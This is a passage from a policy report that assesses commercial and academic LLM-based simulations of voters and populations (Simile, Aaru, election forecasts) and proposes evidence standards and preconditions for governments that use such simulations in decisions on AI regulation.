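Political campaigns could buy simulations of voters long before language models existed. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in New York in 1959, sorted the American electorate into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". It used opinion surveys and election returns going back to 1952, and grouped political issues into 52 clusters, according to an account excerpted by Bunk. Digital Trends' *The birth of big data* describes how staff could then ask how each type would react if a candidate took a certain position, and get an answer in about 40 minutes.

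The company advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign to take a strong position on civil rights and to talk openly about his Catholicism. Kennedy did both and won, but nobody has shown that the simulation influenced him. A 1961 article in *Harper's Magazine* concluded that the simulation may at most have given "some psychological support" to strategists who already agreed with it, even though its writer also did public relations for the company.

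Later clients were less satisfied. *The New York Times* cancelled a contract for election analysis after faulty trials. In Vietnam, the company worked for the Pentagon's research agency, mostly using questionnaires rather than simulations, and the questions made little sense in translation. The agency ended the projects, and by August 1970 the company was bankrupt.

The client's success in the Kennedy episode is weak evidence of influence because nobody recorded what the client would otherwise have done. The stadium study is better evidence because it includes the officials' initial preference, which was to move the coordinators.

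### What Simile and Aaru claim

The best-known company in today's market is Simile, whose founders include Joon Sung Park and other creators of Smallville and the simulation of 1,052 Americans. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation (The Next Web, *To find out what customers think*, 2026). CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. That is close to a public health question, but the article doesn't report whether any more patients took their medicine.

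Simile claims that its answers are 85 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the group, but The Next Web doesn't report what those figures measure. Park also says that customers can "test out countless interventions", although the agents in the latest version of his academic study greatly exaggerated experimental effects. Simile's commercial model may do better, but a buyer should ask for evidence that it can predict the effects of interventions as well as people's answers.

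In another of its published successes, the model correctly forecast eight of ten analysts' questions on a simulated earnings call, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). With ten questions, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. Analysts also ask many of the same questions every quarter, so the useful comparison is with how many a list of last quarter's questions would have predicted.

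Simile charges partly by the number of agents, so a larger panel costs more even though the extra agents do not reduce its bias. Bain Capital Ventures, one of Simile's investors, already lists politics in *The Human Layer of AI* among the fields that such simulations could transform.

Its rival Aaru builds agents from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the consultancies EY and Accenture. Co-founder Ned Koh tells prospective clients not to trust the model and asks them for an old survey, which Aaru repeats without seeing the results. This is a reasonable first test if the survey was never published.

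Koh's example is an EY survey of 3,600 people in 30 countries. Asked whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, 82 per cent said yes. Aaru's agents said yes about 40 per cent of the time, and Koh puts the real figure at 20 to 30 per cent. The agents were much closer than the people, but still 10 to 20 points too high, and this is one question that the company selected. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) cites the same exercise as a success because Aaru's results closely matched the original survey. Both accounts can be true of different questions. But if matching the survey counts as accuracy and differing from it counts as correcting it, no result could count against the model. The test needs an outcome, chosen in advance, to show whether the survey or the model is closer to the truth.

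Aaru does not disclose how its system works, but Koh says the system failed to predict the behaviour of individuals such as Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, however much data it had on them. This limitation matters for simulations of AI regulation, where a few company heads and officials may decide the outcome.

### Aaru and the 2024 election

Aaru's most public test was the 2024 American presidential election. The company had already attracted attention when its forecast for an earlier election came within 371 votes of the result, Semafor reported. In September, its agents had Kamala Harris winning the national popular vote by 4.2 points, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem*, but Donald Trump won it by about 1.5.

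On the eve of the vote, Chua (2024) published Aaru's final probabilities in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*. They came from at least a thousand agents in each state that had received news up to the previous midnight.

| State | Aaru's favourite | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Trump |
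| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | Trump |

Aaru also picked the winner in two of three Senate races. Forecasts can be scored more fairly by averaging the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the actual winner, where lower is better. Aaru's seven state forecasts score 0.226, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving both candidates 50 per cent in every state. That small advantage means little because the seven states tend to move together, which makes them closer to one observation than to seven.

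In Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink replied that a forecast of 53 to 47 is not significantly different from a result of 48 to 52. That is fair, and it also means that a correct call in such a close race would have proved little. Fink also said that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling, which the evidence does not support. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the pollsters' professional association, AAPOR, found that public polls had been largely accurate and had correctly shown a close race. Aaru's estimate of the Georgia vote was very good, but at least twelve other pollsters did as well or better in a comparison by American Research Group.

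Aaru now points to New York City's mayoral primary. Roytburg reports that the company's simulation came within 2,000 votes of the final count. The article puts turnout at nearly 2 million, which seems too high for a primary, so a buyer would first have to find out which election it was. The buyer should also ask whether Aaru published the forecast before the vote and how many other forecasts it made.

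### Tests in the 2026 midterms

Other teams tested simulated voters on the congressional elections of November 2026, whose results no model could have memorised. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, five weeks before the vote. Against preliminary results, the simulation missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight). The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners and the polls 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but it finalised its forecasts before the election.

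In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters for the House of Representatives using personas given biographies, memories of major events and selected news. The simulated voters preferred the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Verasight's simulated voters had instead leaned 5.7 points too far towards the Republicans on average. The two comparisons use different elections and benchmarks, but they give a buyer no reason to assume that all simulated electorates share the same political bias, which a standard adjustment could remove.

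Neither team tested Simile's or Aaru's product. The companies could supply the missing evidence by publishing forecasts before the next election. Forecasts of the results of policy trials already under way would be even more useful to a government client.

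## Deciding whether a simulation may count in a policy decision

The university officials who planned the stadium evacuation relied on their simulation for some purposes but not for others. An official who receives a simulation of an AI rule must also decide what to use it for. A result that justifies reconsidering one clause of a draft law may be far too weak to justify passing the law.

### How much researchers would allow

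Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues take the most hopeful view, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They describe five obstacles: simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups, tend to give answers that please the user, reach human-looking answers by non-human means, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. They think researchers can overcome all five, partly because models have improved so quickly. In the 2024 version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' study of survey experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual effects, adjusted for measurement error, was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.84 for members of the public. But the study did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones researchers could learn most from.

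For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for exploratory work and for pilot studies, which try out a design before the real study. A false lead does little harm there, and missing an interesting possibility may do more. They place complete studies without human participants, including tests of large government policies, at the difficult end of their scale. So even the method's advocates don't claim that it is ready for the use that interests ministries most. They would also let pilot simulations estimate effect sizes, but those estimates need a caveat because simulated people often exaggerate effects.

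In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the claims a simulation can support according to how well the average and variance of its agents' behaviour match human data. If the average matches but the variance is too small, they would allow only qualitative claims about the group, such as that companies report fewer incidents once their competitors stop reporting. They would not trust the simulation for the exact share of companies that stop, or for what any one company does. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may reveal little about people.

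In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, GPT-4 agents favoured the same numbers as people did, 33, 50 and 66, but chose the less popular numbers much less often than people did. A researcher could have learned from the agents which guesses are popular, but not how many people make each one.

Wu and colleagues care about spread because differences between people often drive what a group does, as with the managers whose thresholds for concealing incidents had almost the same average. They add that if all the agents behave alike, researchers can often calculate the group's behaviour with a few equations instead of a simulation. In their review of 21 influential studies, 14 compared the average with human data, but only 9 compared the spread. Nine of the 21 asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, and only four of those compared both the average and the spread.

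This boundary is useful but not strict enough for policy. Agents can match the average and spread of people's current behaviour and still respond to a new rule in the wrong direction. Several of Bin Tareaf's models reacted to punishment in the opposite way to people. An official therefore needs evidence that the agents respond to a change as people do before accepting even a qualitative claim such as "penalties would help".

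Taillandier and colleagues would restrict the method further. They consider language-model agents unsuited to confirmatory research and precise forecasts, including those of policy impacts, and would use them to generate hypotheses. One reason is that modellers can't defend behavioural rules that are hidden in a language model's parameters. Another is that fluent output encourages people to trust a model more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. The cost of each run also makes thorough sensitivity tests difficult.

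Safety training can limit even the hypotheses that a simulation generates, according to Taillandier and colleagues. A model trained to be helpful and harmless may refuse to act out aggression or deceit, so a plausible disaster never appears in the simulation. An official can follow up a problem that does appear, but should not be reassured if none does. If no simulated AI company lies to the regulator, the reason may be that the model was trained to avoid deceit.

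All three groups would accept exploratory use today, but they differ more on what would justify going further. Anthis and colleagues would be more comfortable with simulations in a field once the simulations had predicted new human data there, and they want teams to register simulated predictions alongside forecasts by human experts. A flat ban on using simulations for anything beyond generating hypotheses is easier to apply, which matters in an office without a statistician, but it would give developers no reason to test their simulations.

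### Three preconditions

Even an accurate simulation leaves open who may be simulated and who is accountable for the result. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) illustrate this with a simulation of a country's immigrants. A government could use it to design better housing and health services, or to find the enforcement strategy that excludes the most people. A more accurate simulation would serve both purposes better. Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using such simulations in policy.

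**Simulations of marginalised groups should not be treated as neutral technical outputs.** For example, a simulation might predict that few disabled workers will take up AI retraining. The data behind it may come from years when courses were held in buildings that wheelchair users could not enter. If the prediction goes into the policy record as a technical finding, the exclusion starts to look like the workers' own preference, and later teams may calibrate their models to it. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same barriers shaped all of it.

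Luo and colleagues would therefore give such predictions a significant role only if the simulation team checks them against what the community itself reports, produces the calibration data together with that community, and discloses which behaviour the model can't capture. If the team can't do all this for every group, it should limit the simulation to the groups for which it can, and the policy record should prominently name the groups left out.

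A simulation can meet this precondition and still show inequality. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes and makes half of its simulated chief executives women, although about 90 per cent of those at the 500 largest American companies were men in 2024. An accurate simulation would reproduce that figure. The harm comes from presenting it as a fact about what women want. Leaving a group out can also do harm, because the government may then assess a policy's effects on everyone except the people it is most likely to hurt. A department that accepts such an omission should have to find other evidence about the group, such as interviews or a survey.

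**The people being simulated should take part.** Luo and colleagues want the people concerned to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and later to help validate it. Before the results inform a recommendation, these people should receive a plain-language account of the results and their limits, and have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. Asking for comments on a finished simulation is not enough. Participation has a practical benefit as well as an ethical one. A few graduates could probably have told the stadium team about their waiting relatives before it built two versions of the stadium that left those relatives out.

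Luo and colleagues go too far, though, in treating any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. People can mispredict their own behaviour. If Aaru's account is right, most heirs who said in EY's survey that they would keep their parents' wealth manager did not. Policymakers should not use the result until someone explains the divergence, and they should give records of what people did more weight than the predictions of either the model or the community.

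Participation may turn into lobbying when the simulated population includes powerful companies, for example if the leading AI developers help set the assumptions in a simulation of AI regulation. A department can limit this by publishing which assumptions each participant asked for and by giving the people the rule protects at least as much say as the companies.

**Someone must be accountable for a simulation used in policy.** When a policy based on a simulation does harm, the developer and the client can blame each other, and the minister can blame both. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, particularly if it has an interest in the outcome. People affected by the decision need a formal way to contest both the simulation's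 design and its use. The record also matters for legal claims. American discrimination law can offer a remedy when a policy falls hardest on a protected group, but claimants need a decision they can trace to somebody. They have nothing to challenge if the important choice was which groups to simulate separately and nobody disclosed it.

### Development and deployment reports

Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". The idea comes from model cards, short documents that describe how well a machine-learning model performs. In the development part, developers would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, why that validation was sufficient, and who is qualified to interpret the output. In the deployment part, they would record how clients have used the simulation, including the failures, and update that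 record with each new use.

If developers had to enter each forecast in the deployment record before the result was known, the record would be especially valuable to buyers. It would show how many forecasts a developer made besides the successes it advertises.

Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, and think voluntary guidelines can work while few people build and use them. That may hold for universities, but companies that compete for clients and keep their methods secret have less reason to publish their failures, so a government would do better to require the report as a condition of purchase.

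### Costs and misuse by those in power

Participation and independent validation could easily cost more than the simulation, and they take away much of the speed that attracted officials to it. That is a good reason to require less of simulations used only to raise questions, but not to relax the checks on a forecast that could lead to companies closing or benefits being cut. If there is no time for the checks, a government can still use the simulation to look for gaps in its emergency plan and base the decision on other evidence.

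The preconditions offer less protection against a government that wants to misuse the tool. Such a government could test an AI surveillance law on simulated citizens to find the wording that provokes the least opposition, or to identify which groups would protest and where. It is unlikely to invite those groups to help design the simulation. Because guidelines work only when agencies are willing to follow them, this misuse calls for legal limits on what agencies may simulate and an auditor or court that can demand the records.

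A department can also misuse simulations in a subtler way, by commissioning ten and publishing only the one that supports the minister's position. Departments could prevent this by registering every simulation when they commission it and listing the unused ones alongside the one they cite.

Publishing a simulation can create risks. A published simulation of a stadium evacuation would help an attacker as well as the emergency staff, and a detailed simulation of how companies evade an AI rule might show them how to do it. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to checking official analysis, lets departments keep a model off their public lists if people might change their behaviour on learning of it. A sensible compromise would give the independent validator everything and the public everything except the dangerous details, with a stated reason for each omission.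 Details that would only cause commercial embarrassment should still be published.

### What existing rules require

Governments already have rules for deciding whether to rely on a model, and most of them apply to language-model agents with some adjustment. The UK rules are the most general. The Government Analysis Function divides the work among a commissioner who requests the analysis, an analyst who carries it out, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. One person may hold several of these roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. Riskier analyses need more checking, such as those that use a new method or heavily influence a decision. A department remains accountable when a contractor does the work. Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year.

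The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise way to decide how much evidence a model needs. In *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), it asks drug developers to state the question the model will help answer and the exact role it will play. They then rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Influence is the weight the model's output carries beside the other evidence, and it is high if the model is the only evidence. Consequence covers both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Together, the two ratings determine the model risk, and a higher risk calls for a more demanding evaluation.

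The scheme transfers well to AI policy. A simulation that suggests a clearer reporting form carries low risk, because officials can test the form and withdraw it. The same simulation carries high risk if it is the only reason to exempt a whole class of AI systems from safety checks. A developer therefore needs separate approval for each question and each use. The guidance is not binding and covers only medicines, but it expressly includes agent-based models and AI. The EU's medicines regulator adopted the same framework in January 2026 (*ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026).

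The FDA's earlier guidance for medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built from physics or other known mechanisms. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented its nine steps in a webinar of the same name. Before collecting evidence, manufacturers define the question, the model's role and the risk, then choose what evidence to collect and what standard it has to meet. For a laboratory test, the lowest standard might be a single sample, the next several samples, and the highest a statistically adequate number. Afterwards, they have to explain whether the evidence was good enough, in a report separate from the simulation's results. A ministry could grade tests of an agent society's robustness in the same way, from one language model and one wording up to several of each.

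The device guidance excludes models that learn purely from data. If a model combines learned and mechanical parts, the guidance covers only the mechanical parts. In AgentSociety, it would cover the formula that sends agents to a café but not the language model that determines whether they want to go out. The FDA has since drafted a separate seven-step procedure for AI used in decisions about drugs. This procedure also bases its requirements on the model's role and risk, and the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises it in *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*.

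Luo and colleagues refer decision-makers to *Using Models for Policymaking*, a 2023 EU publication on the questions to ask when somebody presents them with a simulation. The European Commission's guidelines require an impact assessment, the official study that accompanies a major proposal, to describe its analytical methods in an annex. The Commission's public inventory, MIDAS, also lists the models it uses. Such disclosure lets outsiders criticise a conventional model's equations, but it helps less when the annex can only name a commercial language model and reproduce the prompts.

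American agencies must follow information-quality guidelines that the White House budget office issued in 2002, which require influential information to be transparent enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce it. If confidentiality prevents that, the agency must carry out and document especially rigorous robustness checks. Luo and colleagues want affected people to have a right to contest, and the guidelines already provide part of it by letting them ask the agency for a correction. A simulation on a commercial platform whose workings are secret would need the stricter checks, and the agency could carry them out only if the vendor let it change the prompts and the model.

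American courts have a different test. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method and what its known error rate is. Hardly anyone could state an error rate for policy effects simulated with language-model agents. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A consultant who infers the effect of a fine from a simulation's match with survey answers leaves such a gap. These rules govern trials, but a ministry could likewise require the team that submits a simulation to show that it is reliable.

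### Where language-model agents strain these rules

The first difficulty is that a developer may update or withdraw a language model before anyone challenges the simulation. Under the UK guidance, analysis should be repeatable, with allowance for randomness. If the team stores every prompt and reply, an outsider can check the calculations but can't find out what the agents would have done with a neutral prompt. A model with downloadable weights solves this, because the validator can keep a copy. The best such models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones, so a team may want to run the main comparison on both. The Government Analysis Function also recommends a "sunset date" after which nobody should use an analysis without a review. For an agent society, this could be the day the developer retires the model, or earlier if the industry is changing quickly.

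Training data are harder to assess. The UK guidance tells analysts to assess the quality of the data used to pretrain a model, but they can't do this if the developer keeps the data secret. They can only test the model for signs of contamination, such as recognition and memorised behaviour. Because these tests can't prove that there is no contamination, the use of a simulation that depends on undisclosed training data should be more limited.

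Checking a model usually involves verification, which tests whether the program does what its design specifies, and validation, which tests whether the model is right for its purpose. An engineer can verify a model of a heart valve by comparing the program's answer with a known solution of the equations. In an agent society, a reviewer can verify that the program deducted the right fee and showed each agent the right messages. But there is no fixed equation for what an agent should do, so a reviewer has no known solution to compare with a simulated manager's decision to conceal an incident. An official therefore has to rely far more on validation with human data, and should not overlook its absence because a report covers software testing at length.

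### An admission table

The table below combines these rules with the evidence on language-model agents. It is original to this report, and no government has adopted it. Each use must also meet the requirements in the rows above it.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Disclosures | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising questions | Somebody checks the idea against the draft, the law or expert knowledge | Client, model version, prompts and number of runs | The team reports how common a problem is, or offers its absence as reassurance |
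| Stress-testing a draft | The failure recurs across seeds, wordings and three model families, and fades when the team removes its supposed cause | All rules and permitted actions, refusals by the model, and versions in which the draft did not fail | A prompt or rule dictates the failure, or the team calls the draft safe because it passed |
| Ranking options | The order survives a preregistered design audit, matches real outcomes for at least five comparable options and is more accurate than a direct forecast | Every version tried, gaps between options with margins of error, results for each affected group, and an independent validator's report | Irrelevant wording changes the order, or the outcome measure leaves out a major cost or benefit |
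| Forecasting the size of an effect | Human outcomes with and without the policy or a very close one, statistical calibration, and lower errors than rival forecasts on outcomes after the model's training ended | The human data, the full record of past errors and an expiry date | The evidence consists only of realism scores, or the margin of error includes effects that would lead to opposite decisions |

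The evidence for a stress test resembles Bin Tareaf's second tier, which also requires three model families. The design audit can follow the card proposed by Ye and colleagues. The minimum of five comparable options is a judgement based on arithmetic. Three options can be ordered in six ways, so a simulation that ranks them at random has a one in six chance of getting the order right. With five options, the chance is one in 120.

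Ranking policies requires less accuracy than forecasting their effects, because a simulation can exaggerate the effects and still put them in the right order. But a ministry that compares a licence with no rule has to know whether the licence's benefits exceed its costs, so that comparison belongs in the last row, even if the consultants call it a ranking.

Who should check a simulation also depends on the stakes. For the first two uses, a colleague outside the project can do it if mistakes would do little harm and could be reversed. If a simulation would be the main reason for a decision with serious consequences, an independent validator should examine it, whatever its use. Many simulations submitted today would probably qualify for the first row and few for the last. A ministry that finds this too strict can still use the simulation's ideas and get numbers from a pilot or from past policies.

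### A fictional submission on an AI licence

Suppose a department drafts a rule under which a company needs a licence before it trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. It is also considering two milder designs. One would require a licence only after a serious incident, and the other would simply keep a register of large training runs. An association of AI developers pays consultants to simulate all three. A single language model plays the regulator and the country's 40 developers, 8 large and 32 small, over five simulated years. The consultants run each design 30 times and report four findings:

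1. Some developers split a large training run into two smaller ones that need no licence.
2. Applications pile up because the regulator has no deadline.
3. The register is the best design, the licence after an incident comes second, and the full licence is the worst.
4. The full licence closes seven of the 32 small developers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.6 to 7.4.

They add, as evidence of realism, that the agents gave the same answers as real employees to 84 per cent of the questions in a survey of AI start-ups.

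The department treats the first finding as a question to check. A lawyer reads the draft and sees that the limit applies to each training run separately, so a company could avoid it by splitting the run. The department rewrites the definition. Anyone can see the gap in the text, so it doesn't matter whether real developers would have thought of the trick as often as the agents did.

The second finding serves as a stress test, so the department asks for more runs. With a 90-day deadline, the backlog disappears in 28 of 30 runs, and models from three other companies show the same pattern under several wordings of the prompts. Officials who have run other licensing schemes recognise the problem. The department adds a deadline but doesn't publish the simulated waiting time of 14 months, which nobody has compared with real waiting times.

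It rejects the ranking. The prompt for every developer describes licences as slow, costly and hostile to innovation. When the validator removes that sentence, the second and third designs swap places in two of the four models. The outcome measure is an even bigger problem, because the consultants ranked the designs by how many companies survived and did not count accidents prevented. A register places the lightest burden on companies, so it was almost certain to rank first.

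The forecast of seven closures fails too. When the validator has the simulated developers choose at random, six of the 32 still close, so the licence fee and the starting budgets explain most of the result. The narrow interval shows only how much the result varied between random seeds. The survey respondents had never needed a licence, so the validator can't use their opinions to correct the simulated effect.

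The department considers collecting the missing evidence by making a random half of the small developers join the scheme a year before the rest. With only 16 companies in each group, this would provide little evidence. If 22 per cent closed in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, the difference would be 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 23. The department instead looks at what happened to small companies when other industries introduced licences, and asks the consultants for a direct forecast from the same language model for comparison.

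The submission also falls short of the preconditions. The association's members and the company that makes the language model would have to pay for licences. The consultants validated their own work, so the department had to appoint the validator itself. Small developers helped to write the scenarios, but nobody asked the people the rule is meant to protect. When the department publishes the submission for comment, a patients' group objects that the simulation contains no one whom an unsafe medical AI could harm. The department agrees and records the objection alongside the names of the officials who accepted the first two findings and refused the others. The minister may still choose the register, but has to justify the choice with other evidence.
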